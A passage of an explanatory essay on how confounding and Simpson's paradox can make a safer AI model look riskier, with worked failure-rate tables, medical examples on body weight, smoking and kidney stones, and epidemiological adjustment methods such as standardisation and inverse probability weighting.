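# Confounding in AI safety comparisons: how task difficulty and deployment context can make a safer model look riskier

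## How a shared cause can reverse a safety comparison

A safety comparison between AI models is a finding that one model misbehaves more often, or more seriously, than another. Developers and outside testers run benchmarks and staged attacks to give each model a measured risk, either before people use it or separately from that use. Once people are using the model, the evidence can also include its failure rate, which is the share of tasks or conversations that end in an unwanted event, such as a leaked password, a deleted file or a botched job.

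A model that tests as safer can still fail more often in use, even when the test results and failure counts are accurate. This can happen when a shared cause, such as the difficulty of the work, keeps measured risk low and raises the failure rate at the same time.

Companies use these comparisons to decide which version of a model to ship and what to tell the public about it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) credits an update to ChatGPT's default model with a 65 to 80% cut in responses that fall short of the company's standards in conversations about mental and emotional distress. Regulation also relies on such comparisons. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would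 fall under those duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Under the Code, a developer may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference on a set of light benchmarks. The scores track capability, so a low one counts in the model's favour. The developer of a model in that class can skip independent external evaluation and need not publish a summary of its risk report. The Code's glossary lists control of confounding variables among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but doesn't specify what that control involves.

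Smoking is the standard medical example of a misleading shared cause, because it makes people both thinner and more likely to die. A study that compares thin people with heavier ones without accounting for smoking will show extra deaths among the thin, and researchers may wrongly blame thinness. For AI models, task difficulty or deployment setting can likewise be a shared cause of low measured risk and failure in use. A model with low measured risk can then have a high failure rate, even though the low measured risk does not cause the failures.

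### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A simple causal diagram has one point for the model that handles a task, one for failure, and one for a third variable. An arrow from one point to another means that the first influences the second. A safety comparison is meant to measure the model's effect on failure, and the right way to treat the third variable depends on the direction of the arrows connecting it to the other two points.

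A third variable is a confounder if it influences both which model gets used and whether a failure occurs. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives a programming example in which the difficulty of a code repository may affect both which AI assistant a developer chooses and whether the resulting patch works. If it does, a raw comparison of the assistants' records mixes the effect of the assistant with the effect of the repository's difficulty.

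A mediator is a third variable that the model affects and that in turn affects the chance of failure. Suppose one model tends to ask for administrator rights on the computer where it works, and those rights make accidents more likely. The rights are a mediator because they are partly an effect of the model and are one of the ways it does damage.

A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. It biases a comparison only when someone selects cases by it. Pearl (2013) illustrates this with two coins in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*. If you toss both many times and keep only the tosses with at least one tail, the second coin always shows tails when the first shows heads, but only half the time when the first shows tails. The coins are independent, yet their results are linked in the selected tosses. The same thing happens if a safety team reads only sessions that were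 hard or went wrong. Every easy session in that set must have gone wrong to be included, while many of the hard ones went fine, so someone who studied only that set would conclude that easy work is more dangerous.

### Two models and two thousand tasks

In an invented example, Model A fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while Model B fails on 2% and 15%. A is safer on both kinds of task, so the company that runs the models gives A most of the hard ones.

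| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 failures in 200 (1%) | 80 failures in 800 (10%) | 82 failures in 1,000 (8.2%) |
| Model B | 16 failures in 800 (2%) | 30 failures in 200 (15%) | 46 failures in 1,000 (4.6%) |

In a crude comparison, which uses overall failure rates without adjusting for the tasks each model did, A fails nearly twice as often as B.

The arithmetic is that of a weighted average. Each model's overall rate averages its rate on easy tasks and its rate on hard tasks, and the weights are its case mix, the proportions of easy and hard work that it faced:

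A: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

B: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%

A's average mostly reflects its higher rate on hard tasks, while B's mostly reflects its lower rate on easy tasks. A smaller imbalance can also reverse the comparison. If hard tasks make up a share *h* of A's work, A's overall rate in per cent is 1 + 9*h*. With B at 20% hard tasks and an overall rate of 4.6%, A looks worse whenever more than 40% of its tasks are hard.

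Case mix can reverse a comparison only if the two models' ranges of failure rates overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) points out that an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates in the strata, which are groups of cases alike in the third variable, such as all the hard tasks. Here A's rates range from 1% to 10% and B's from 2% to 15%. If A had failed on only 1.5% of hard tasks, no allocation of work could have made it look worse than B, whose overall rate cannot drop below 2%.

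Now suppose the company believes the crude comparison and moves all 2,000 tasks to B. If B's failure rate on each kind of task stays the same, it will fail on 20 of the 1,000 easy tasks and 150 of the 1,000 hard ones. That is 170 failures, up from 128 under the old arrangement. Moving everything to A would have reduced the total to 110. The old arrangement gave A its bad record, but it also led to fewer failures than the 140 the company could have expected from splitting the easy and hard tasks evenly between the models.

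### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in every group within it. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known example from early pandemic data. A larger share of Covid-19 cases were fatal in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) identifies two conditions, an overlooked confounder and an uneven allocation of it between the groups. Both are necessary. If A had received harder work but difficulty had not affected failure, or if difficulty had mattered but both models had received the same mix of tasks, the overall rates would have ranked the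 models correctly.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from five coding agents. It measured acceptance by the projects' maintainers, not safety, but it found two conditions that can reverse a comparison. Acceptance rates varied by task, and the agents did different mixes of tasks. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and between 22% and 28% of each of the other agents'. Overall, maintainers accepted 77.9% of changes from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% from the agent Devin, but the order reversed on test-writing tasks, where they accepted 64.7% of Devin's changes and 59.6% of Codex's.

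That is one category out of nine, and the gap on it was not statistically significant, so it falls well short of Simpson's paradox. In another analysis of coding agents, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex led both overall and in most task types. Splitting the data by task often leaves the ranking unchanged. In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of a full reversal was at most about 3% when the numbers in the table were random. But people don't assign work to AI models at random. Someone who deliberately sends the hard tasks to the best model creates the imbalance that a reversal requires, so I would not rely on the 3% figure for comparing AI models.

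### Why the table cannot settle which figure to trust

In the example of A and B, the separate rates for easy and hard tasks give the right answer, but this doesn't mean that dividing the data more finely is always better.

The same numbers would lead to a different conclusion if the "hard" column were relabeled "ran with administrator rights" and the "easy" column "ran with limited rights". In this version, both models receive the same kind of work and each chooses its own rights. A takes administrator rights on 800 of its 1,000 tasks, and B takes them on 200. A still fails less often than B within each column, but its habit of taking administrator rights is part of how it behaves, and anyone who deploys A gets that habit too. The overall figures are therefore the right ones to compare, and with 82 failures against B's 46, A is the more dangerous model.

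So the same counts can support opposite verdicts, depending only on how they came about. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick illustrated this in 1981 with two examples that used the same numbers. The third variable was a patient's gender in one example, which treatment does not change, and a plant's height in the other, which depended on the variety under study. Pearl replaces plant height with blood pressure. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure hides part of the drug's effect. No further statistics can distinguish the two situations, because either causal structure could produce any data the other could. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, likewise treats the choice between the combined and the separate figures as a causal problem that statistical criteria cannot solve.

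Simpson had noticed that the sensible reading varied between his two examples. He preferred the separate tables for a medical treatment given to men and women, but the combined table for a deck of playing cards. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding explained the difference in 2011, and Pearl adopts their explanation. In the medical example, gender was a common cause of the other two variables, while in the card example, paint on the cards was a common effect of the other two, or a collider.

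Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for deciding whether to use the combined or the separate figures. When there is a single third variable, the separate figures are the right ones to use if that variable meets two conditions. First, it must not be an effect of the model, directly or through intermediate steps. Second, holding it fixed must block every path between the model and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the model, since such paths carry association without causation. Task difficulty meets both conditions in the example of A and B, because neither model makes its tasks hard and, by construction, only difficulty influences both the allocation and the outcome. Administrator rights don't meet the first condition, because they are an effect of the model. In real data the second condition is harder to meet, because other shared causes may remain, in which case the combined and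 separate figures may both be wrong.

The same framework explains why the reversal seems paradoxical. Pearl proves that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup and does not change the subgroups' relative sizes, it must also make the outcome more likely in the whole population. Assigning tasks to A does not make them harder, so switching to A cannot reduce failures on both easy and hard tasks while increasing them overall. People are right to find that idea absurd. Their mistake is to read the gap between 8.2% and 4.6% as the effect of choosing a model, when most of it reflects which tasks each model was given.

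Even when a variable is a mediator, the separate figures can be the right ones to use, depending on the question. *The Simpson and Bias Amplification Paradoxes* (Elazar, 2024) applies the paradox to the evaluation of language models and starts from admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women had higher admission rates both in departments that were easy to enter (80% against 62%) and in those that were hard to enter (27% against 26%). Elazar draws the department as a mediator, since gender influences where people apply. The departmental figures show whether departments favour men among their own applicants, while the totals show whether women end up with a smaller chance of a place. Similarly, a buyer who intends to give every model only limited rights should look only at the column for limited rights, where A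 is the better choice.

In *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, Dong, Cai and Zhao argue that confounding cannot explain some instances of Simpson's paradox. Their argument does not justify ranking A and B by overall failure rates when B had the easier work.

### Three routes to a low measured risk and a high failure rate

**Hard work goes to the model with the best score.** This is what happened with A and B. Companies do it deliberately, partly to save money and partly for safety. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes routers, programs that estimate how difficult each query is and send easy ones to small models and hard ones to large models. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reported that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had followed safety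 guidelines more consistently in tests and resisted adversarial prompts better. OpenAI would therefore soon send them some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message.

That policy seems sensible. It also concentrates the conversations most likely to end badly on the model with the best test results, which would skew any later count of bad outcomes per model against that model.

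Routers rely on estimates of difficulty, which can be systematically wrong. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* audits a router that sent questions in African American English, or in the English of second-language writers, to a weaker tier than the same questions in standard English. Even a leading cloud model did measurably worse on some of these varieties of English. A person's English therefore affects both which model answers and how good the answer is, so it is a separate confounder that sorting tasks by difficulty would miss.

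**Weak models fail on hard prompts.** A model can look harmless because it is not capable enough to do harm. Tests of web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, reveal this when they report more than one number. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions on a web page for the agent to follow. It reports how often attacks get the agent to start following the planted instructions (the intermediate attack success rate), how often they reach their goal (the end-to-end rate), and how well the agent does ordinary tasks.

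Suppose two agents each face 100 attacks. The weak agent starts to obey in 60 cases but completes the attacker's task in only 3, while the strong one starts in 20 and completes 15. The weak agent is five times safer by the end-to-end rate, although it is three times as easy to hijack. Its difficulty in completing tasks lowers its measured risk, but also leaves its users with half-made bookings and wrong orders. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* recognises a version of this problem and calls for evaluation teams to have the means to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a model's capability scores. Such errors matter more when a low score helps a model qualify for an exemption, even though the Code also sets other conditions and calls for a safety margin.

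**High-stakes settings have stricter safeguards and more hostile users.** A bank that lets a model near its customers' accounts will add filters and require a person to approve large transfers. When the bank tests the model with these safeguards in place, the measured risk is low. But a bank also attracts thieves, so its version may well suffer more successful attacks per thousand conversations than the same model on a recipe website with hardly any safeguards. An analyst comparing the two might decide that the safeguards were useless or even harmful, although the bank would have lost far more without them. The setting is the shared cause, because it affects both how strict the safeguards are and how many attackers the model faces. The Code's list of risk sources covers both, including the level of human oversight and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

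Giving every model the same prompts removes the uneven allocation of work within the test. The two models' averages then use the same weights, so a model that is safer on each kind of task must also be safer overall. If a share *h* of the prompts is hard, A fails on 1 + 9*h* per cent of all prompts and B on 2 + 13*h* per cent, so A's rate is lower for every *h*. On 500 easy and 500 hard prompts, A would fail 55 times and B 85. The size of the gap still depends on the choice of prompts, from one percentage point on an all-easy test to five on an all-hard one.

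Identical prompts don't block the other two routes. An agent that isn't capable enough to finish an attack will still fail to finish it when other models face the same attack, and the test doesn't include the bank's thieves. The guarantee also doesn't apply after release. Once users or routers choose which model gets which task, the resulting failure rates can show the same reversal as before.

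## Medical studies: smoking, body weight and severity of illness

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about smoking and body weight. Most of their evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers record people's weight and habits, follow them for years and count the deaths. The usual measure of weight is the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The World Health Organization defines a BMI below 18.5 as underweight, 18.5 to 25 as normal, 25 to 30 as overweight and 30 or more as obese. Most of the studies report hazard ratios, which divide the death rate in one group by the rate in a reference group, usually people of normal weight. A hazard ratio of 1.10 means a death rate 10% higher than the reference group's, and 0.95 means one 5% lower.

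Smoking makes thinness look too dangerous. It also makes extra weight look too safe, because the reference group contains more smokers than the heavier groups. In *How Dangerous Is Obesity?*, Stokes and Preston (2016) estimate that smokers in the United States weigh 4 to 5 kg less than non-smokers, and note that people who quit gain about 4.5 kg within a year.

### Looking only at people who never smoked

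The simplest remedy is restriction, in this case comparing thin and heavy people only among those who never smoked. Xu, Cupples and colleagues (2018) did this in *Association of Obesity With Mortality Over 24 Years of Weight History*, using data on 6,197 people from two generations of the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts. They took each person's highest BMI over 24 years of examinations, then counted deaths over an average of 17 more years. In the full sample, people who had been overweight at their heaviest had a hazard ratio of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.18), which is compatible with no difference. Among the 3,075 never-smokers, the ratio was 1.31 (1.13 to 1.51). For moderate obesity, a BMI of 30 to 35, the ratio was 1.27 in the full sample and 1.57 among never-smokers.

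Xu and colleagues had already adjusted the full-sample figures for smoking by classing everyone as a never, former or current smoker. But these categories group someone who smokes five cigarettes a day with someone who smokes forty, and people also misreport how much they smoke. Differences in smoking that the categories miss remain in the estimate as residual confounding. For that reason Fontana and Hu (2014), in *Optimal body weight for health and longevity*, call restricting the analysis to never-smokers the best way to limit the problem.

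In *Body Mass Index and Mortality in Non-Hispanic Black Adults*, Park, Hartge and colleagues (2012) followed 16,471 Black participants in the NIH-AARP Diet and Health Study, a US cohort, for an average of 13 years. All were aged 50 to 71 and free of cancer and heart disease at the start. For each 5 extra units of BMI, the death rate rose by 25% among never-smokers and 7% among former smokers, but did not rise among current smokers.

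Restricting the analysis to never-smokers shrank the apparent benefit of being overweight in this group but did not turn it into a clear harm. Among all participants, overweight people died at 0.83 times the rate of people with a BMI of 20 to 25, even after adjustment for cigarettes per day and time since quitting. Among never-smokers the figure was 0.97, with a wide interval of 0.78 to 1.20 because only 713 of the 2,609 deaths were left to analyse.

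A much larger cohort helps show why the ratios rise. *Body Mass Index and All-Cause Mortality in a Large Prospective Cohort* (Patel, Hildebrand and Gapstur, 2014) analysed about 930,000 US adults in the American Cancer Society's Cancer Prevention Study II, more than 450,000 of whom died over 28 years. The table compares white participants who had a BMI of 30 to 35 with those at 22.5 to 25, and includes only people without known disease when they enrolled.

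| | Relative risk of death | Extra deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had ever smoked | 1.24 | 578 |
| Men who never smoked | 1.50 | 673 |
| Women who had ever smoked | 1.26 | 498 |
| Women who never smoked | 1.39 | 486 |

Obesity looks considerably more dangerous for never-smokers than for people who have smoked when measured by relative risk, but the gap in extra deaths is small for men and absent for women. Stokes and Preston explain that if obesity adds the same number of deaths in both groups, the ratio will be larger among never-smokers, because fewer of them die of other causes. Among women at the reference weight, the death rate was 1,761 per 100,000 for those who had smoked and 1,363 for those who had not. Adding 490 deaths per 100,000 raises the first rate by 28% and the second by 36%.

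A higher ratio among never-smokers therefore does not by itself prove that restricting the analysis to them has removed a bias. Part of the rise comes from moving to a healthier population, whose lower base rate can increase the ratio. But a lower base rate cannot change the sign of a difference, and the sign did change for men with a BMI of 25 to 27.5. Compared with the reference group, they had 26 fewer deaths per 100,000 if they had smoked and 85 more if they had not.

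### When illness causes the low weight

Cancer, heart failure and chronic lung disease also make people thinner and more likely to die. A fatal illness can therefore cause low weight that looks in the data like the cause of death, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. Asking people about their diagnoses catches only some of these cases. Fontana and Hu point out that people with Parkinson's disease begin to lose weight seven or eight years before diagnosis.

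The Framingham records show this effect because they include each person's weight history. People who had never been above normal weight died at a rate of 27.9 per 1,000 a year. Those of normal weight who had once been overweight died at a rate of 47.5, and those who had once been obese at 66.7. A single weigh-in puts all three groups in the "normal" category, which raised that category's death rate to 33.8. Relative to this mixed group, being overweight had a hazard ratio of 0.96, compared with 1.08 when Xu and colleagues used each person's highest weight.

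Few studies have such histories, so many exclude deaths in the first few years. Someone who dies two years after being weighed may well have been ill at the time, while this is less likely for someone who dies fifteen years later. How many years to exclude is uncertain. *Underweight as a risk factor for respiratory death*, a 45-year follow-up of the Whitehall cohort, found that the apparent danger of being underweight shrank with every further five years excluded, and concluded that the usual three or five years are too few. However, *BMI and mortality* (Berrigan, Troiano and Graubard, 2016) cites simulations in which excluding the first two or five years of deaths did not necessarily reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

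Researchers on the HUNT study in Norway avoided the exclusions by using the BMI of people's children as a stand-in for the parents' own (*Confounding by ill health in the observed association between BMI and mortality*). Children tend to resemble their parents in weight, but a parent's undiagnosed cancer does not make the child thin. With this substitute, the extra deaths at low BMI tended to disappear.

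### From ten million people to four million

In 2016 more than 500 researchers pooled 239 cohort studies from 32 countries and combined three kinds of exclusion. The Global BMI Mortality Collaboration (2016), in *Body-mass index and all-cause mortality*, began with 10.6 million people. It excluded anyone who had ever smoked, anyone with a known chronic disease at the start, and the first five years of follow-up. That left 3.95 million people in 189 studies. The collaboration also published the results at each stage, with people of normal weight as the reference group:

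| Analysis | People (millions) | Deaths (millions) | Underweight | Overweight | BMI 30 to 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 10.6 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| Without known disease | 9.1 | 1.21 | 1.81 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Also adjusted for smoking status | 8.8 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Also without the first five years | 7.8 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Never-smokers only | 4.0 | 0.39 | 1.47 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

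The death rate among overweight people went from 5% below that of the normal group to 11% above it, while the excess among underweight people fell from 82% to 47%. In the strictest analysis, mortality was lowest at a BMI of 20 to 25 and rose on both sides. It was 13% higher for people with a BMI of 18.5 to 20, which the World Health Organization counts as normal.

The order of the steps matters for judging the effect of restriction. Excluding people with known disease removed 1.5 million participants and barely changed the ratios. The overweight ratio had already risen above 1 by the fourth row, when 7.8 million people remained. Restricting the analysis to never-smokers then raised the ratio from 1.03 to 1.11 and removed about half of those people and well over half of the remaining deaths. In total, the collaboration excluded 63% of its participants and 76% of the deaths.

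### Thin people who never smoked and still died more

In some Japanese cohorts, the excess mortality among thin people was larger in never-smokers, whereas it should have been smaller if smoking explained it. Miyazaki, Babazono and colleagues followed 16,126 people in four towns for *Effects of Low Body Mass Index and Smoking on All-cause Mortality* (2007). Men with a BMI below 20 had a hazard ratio for death of 1.78 overall and 3.30 among never-smokers. For women, the ratios were 1.92 and 2.33. The thinnest group still had the highest risk after the researchers excluded the first two years of follow-up.

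The ratio of 3.30 rests on only 21 deaths among thin men and 13 in the reference group, and its interval runs from 1.65 to 6.60. The increase over 1.78 may therefore be chance, but the excess itself is less likely to be, since other researchers found it too. *Body Mass Index and Mortality in a Middle-aged Japanese Cohort* by Hayashi, Iwasaki and colleagues (2005) reports hazard ratios of 3.74 for men and 3.39 for women among never-smokers with a BMI below 18.5, also based on few deaths. In the cohort as a whole, the excess among the thinnest did not shrink when the researchers left out the first three years of follow-up.

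*Association Between Body Mass Index and All-Cause Death in Japanese Population* (Hozawa, Hirata and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest Japanese evidence, pooling 13 cohorts with 179,987 people and 17,166 deaths. The relationship between BMI and death did not differ reliably between never-smokers and current smokers (p = 0.12). The researchers then excluded the first five years of follow-up and kept only never-smokers whose cholesterol was not low, since low cholesterol can indicate malnutrition. People with a BMI below 21 still died at a higher rate. At high BMIs, the restriction changed the result in the same direction as in the Western studies, and the excess death rate became significant from a BMI of 28 instead of 30.

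The pattern also appears outside Japan. *Association of BMI with overall and cause-specific mortality*, which covers 3.6 million British adults, found that the link between low BMI and death was only slightly weaker among never-smokers. Even in the strictest analysis by the Global BMI Mortality Collaboration, underweight people had a death rate 47% above normal.

Smoking explains part of the danger associated with thinness, but much of it remains unexplained. Being very thin may be harmful in itself, and Hayashi and colleagues suggest that poor nutrition weakens resistance to disease. The other possible explanation is undetected illness. Hozawa and colleagues lacked detailed records of diseases that cause weight loss, so seriously ill people may have remained in their "healthy" sample. The Whitehall and HUNT findings support the illness explanation, at least in Europe. Studying only never-smokers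 could not have settled the question, because it removes only the effect of smoking.

### The dispute with Katherine Flegal

The argument over whether to exclude smokers and sick people from studies of weight and mortality became unusually bitter. In 2005 Katherine Flegal, then at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and three colleagues estimated that obesity accounted for 112,000 US deaths in 2000. Another CDC team had attributed 365,000 deaths to overweight and obesity together. Flegal's team also found slightly fewer deaths among overweight people than among people of normal weight. In 2013 Flegal and others pooled 97 studies of almost 3 million people and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.94 for overweight people compared with people of normal weight.

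Walter Willett and Frank Hu of the Harvard School of Public Health led the criticism of the 2013 review. Fontana and Hu set out two main objections. The review's reference group mixed lean, active people with heavy smokers and people who had lost weight through illness, which made overweight people look healthy by comparison. The review also left out large studies, with more than 6 million participants in total, because they did not use the standard BMI categories.

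Flegal rejected both objections. In an email quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Weight and mortality* (2013), Flegal defended choosing studies that followed people forward in time and used the standard categories. *The obesity wars and the education of a researcher* (Flegal, 2021) adds that the team that arrived at 365,000 deaths had not excluded smokers or sick people either, so the lack of exclusions could not explain why Flegal's 2005 estimate was lower. Flegal attributes much of the difference to better data, including measured heights and weights from national surveys. According to Knowable Magazine, Flegal's group also tried the adjustments that critics had suggested and reported that the findings did not change.

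The 2016 collaboration was partly responding to Flegal's 2013 review. With no exclusions, the collaboration's ratio for overweight people was 0.95, almost the same as Flegal's 0.94, and it argued that the lack of strict exclusions could explain the earlier result. The collaboration had each person's original records, whereas Flegal's review had only published results and could not apply the same exclusions to every study.

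Flegal, Ioannidis and Doehner (2019), in *Flawed methods and inappropriate conclusions for health policy on overweight and obesity*, replied that the collaboration had relied on "highly selected data" instead of a systematic search. The collaboration had sought only studies, or groups of studies, with at least 100,000 participants, though it says it obtained data on about 97% of the people in those that qualified. Each side accuses the other of leaving out the wrong studies. The exchange ran through several rounds. After members of the collaboration answered an earlier critique, Flegal and Ioannidis (2017), in *A meta-analysis of individual participant data*, responded that the members had ignored the critique's major point.

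Berrigan and colleagues, who include Flegal's co-author Barry Graubard, question whether an estimate that omits about three quarters of the deaths applies to the general population. In *Assessing Uncontrolled Confounding in Associations of Being Overweight With All-Cause Mortality*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2022) calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away each side's result. For a ratio *r* above 1, the threshold is *r* + √(*r*(*r* − 1)). Their reanalysis of the collaboration's data gave a ratio of 1.10, so the threshold was 1.43. A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole association if it had a risk ratio of 1.43 with both being overweight and dying. For Flegal's result, the threshold was 1.36. Mathur and VanderWeele consider confounding of that size plausible in both cases, because many of the studies had little data on people's social and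 physical circumstances.

The critics have the better case on the direction of the bias. The collaboration's ratio rose at each step that dealt with smoking or early deaths, and it passed 1 before the exclusion that removed the most data. But the final figure of 1.11 is for healthy people who never smoked and should not be applied to everyone. The true effect of being overweight may be close to zero. *Toward evidence-based communication on overweight body mass index and mortality*, a later review, concludes that being overweight has little or no association with mortality overall, and that studies that do find an association differ on its direction.

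### Kidney stones and the choice of treatment

Nobody assigns people a body weight, but in the best-known medical example of Simpson's paradox, doctors chose each patient's treatment. They gave the harder cases the treatment that worked better for both easy and hard cases. The example comes from a 1986 *British Medical Journal* paper in which Charig and colleagues compared ways of removing kidney stones. These included open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon reaches the kidney through a small puncture in the back. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or only fragments smaller than 2 mm remained.

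Eight years later Julious and Mullee used the results in the same journal to explain the paradox:

| | Stones under 2 cm | Stones of 2 cm or more | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Puncture | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery succeeded more often than the puncture on both small and large stones, but less often overall. Large stones are harder to clear whatever the method, and they made up 75% of the open operations but only 23% of the punctures. If each treatment had been used on all 700 patients, with the same success rate for each size of stone, open surgery would have succeeded in about 83% of cases and the puncture in about 78%, the reverse of their actual overall rates.

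This well-known example is weak evidence about which treatment works better. None of the three differences in the table is statistically significant by a standard test. The open operations were also done from 1972 to 1980 and the punctures from 1980 to 1985, so patients, equipment and aftercare may have differed in ways that adjusting for stone size does not correct. Julious and Mullee concluded that only randomised trials could show which treatment worked better. Even so, the puncture's higher overall success rate was not a reason to prefer it.

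This is the closest medical parallel to choosing an AI model. A company that sends hard tasks to its best model acts like a surgeon who reserves open surgery for large stones, and in both cases the harder work makes the record look worse. Stone size, like task difficulty, is set before anyone makes the choice. The two treatments can be compared because surgeons had used each of them on both small and large stones. If every large stone had gone to open surgery, no table could have shown how well the puncture would have worked on them. The difference in dates also has a parallel, since a new model often replaces an old one and people may use it for different work.

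The studies of body weight show the drawbacks of restricting a comparison to one subgroup. In the earlier example of Models A and B, keeping only the easy tasks gives the correct ranking but discards 110 of the 128 failures. It also makes B look twice as failure-prone as A, although on hard tasks B fails only one and a half times as often. A company with mostly hard work would do better to keep the hard tasks. But hard tasks vary in difficulty, just as smokers vary in how much they smoke. If A receives the hardest ones, some bias will remain, as it did when researchers grouped light and heavy smokers together.

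## Adjustment methods from epidemiology, applied to model evaluations

Nobody can observe how a task would have gone with a different model. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) points out that usage data record only the outcome of the model that ran. Epidemiologists have the same problem, since no patient both has and does not have an operation. They estimate the missing outcome from the outcomes of similar patients. To do the same for AI models, an evaluator needs to know at least three things about every task: which model did it, whether the model failed, and how hard the task was before the model started.

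In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe the model as the treatment and the prompt as the confounder in model evaluation. They warn that routing prompts by difficulty makes larger models look worse than they are.

### Restriction and direct standardisation

Restriction, the method used in the never-smoker studies, is the simplest adjustment method. Keeping only the hard tasks from the earlier example gives a failure rate of 10% for Model A and 15% for Model B. This result applies only to hard tasks and does not account for differences in difficulty among them.

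Direct standardisation uses all the tasks. The evaluator chooses a standard mix of easy and hard work, then averages each model's failure rates with the same weights:

standardised rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the standard mix) × (model's failure rate in that stratum)

With an even mix, A's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, and B's is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 15% = 8.5%.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) demonstrates standardisation on 20 imaginary heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not, so the operation seems to raise the risk of death by 26%. But 9 of the 12 critically ill patients received a transplant, compared with only 4 of the 8 others. The death rate was two thirds among the critically ill and a quarter among the others, whether or not they received a transplant. After standardisation, the risk is 50% with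 or without the operation.

The even mix is only one possible standard:

| Standard mix | Model A | Model B | Gap (percentage points) | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own work (80% hard) | 8.2% | 12.4% | 4.2 | 1.51 |
| All 2,000 tasks (50% hard) | 5.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 | 1.55 |
| B's own work (20% hard) | 2.8% | 4.6% | 1.8 | 1.64 |

Each row is correct for a different estimand, the exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate, including the population of tasks. A company that plans to retire B and give its work to A should use the last row.

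A has the lower overall failure rate in every row because it is safer on both kinds of task. A hypothetical Model C fails on 0.5% of easy tasks and 12% of hard ones, which makes it safer than A when less than 20% of the tasks are hard and more dangerous when more than 20% are. An evaluator could therefore determine which model looks safer by choosing the mix, and should fix the mix before seeing the results. A company that can tell hard tasks from easy ones in advance doesn't need an average, because it can give the easy ones to C and the hard ones to A.

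Adjustment also makes the result less precise. The crude gap of 3.6 points against A has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 5.7, while the standardised gap of 3.0 points in A's favour has an interval of about 0.2 to 5.8. The standardised interval is wider because half of B's standardised rate depends on only 200 hard tasks, so the misleading crude gap looks more certain.

### Inverse probability weighting

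Weighting produces the same standardised rates in a different way. Tasks count for more if they went to a model that rarely gets tasks of that kind:

weight = 1 ÷ (probability that a task in this stratum goes to this model)

Model A did 200 of the 1,000 easy tasks, a probability of 0.2, so each counts as 1/0.2 = 5 tasks. It did 800 of the 1,000 hard tasks, so each of those counts as 1.25. A's 2 easy failures become 10 and its 80 hard failures become 100, for a failure rate of 110 in 2,000 weighted tasks, or 5.5%. Model B's weights are reversed, at 1.25 for easy tasks and 5 for hard ones. Its 16 easy failures become 20 and its 30 hard failures become 150, for a rate of 8.5%. *Causal Inference* proves that weighting and standardisation always give the same result as long as each model has done some tasks in every stratum.

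Standardisation requires the evaluator to know how often each model fails in each stratum, while weighting requires the probability that each task went to each model. This can be an advantage of weighting in AI evaluations, because a company that runs a router may be able to record those probabilities exactly. Where users choose their own model, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities.

Very large weights make the result unreliable. Suppose B had done only 20 of the 1,000 hard tasks and failed 3. Each of the 20 would count as 50 tasks, and one more failure would raise B's overall failure rate by 2.5 percentage points. The estimated gap between the models would still be about 3 points, but its 95% interval would run from about −5 to 11.

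### Observed and expected failures

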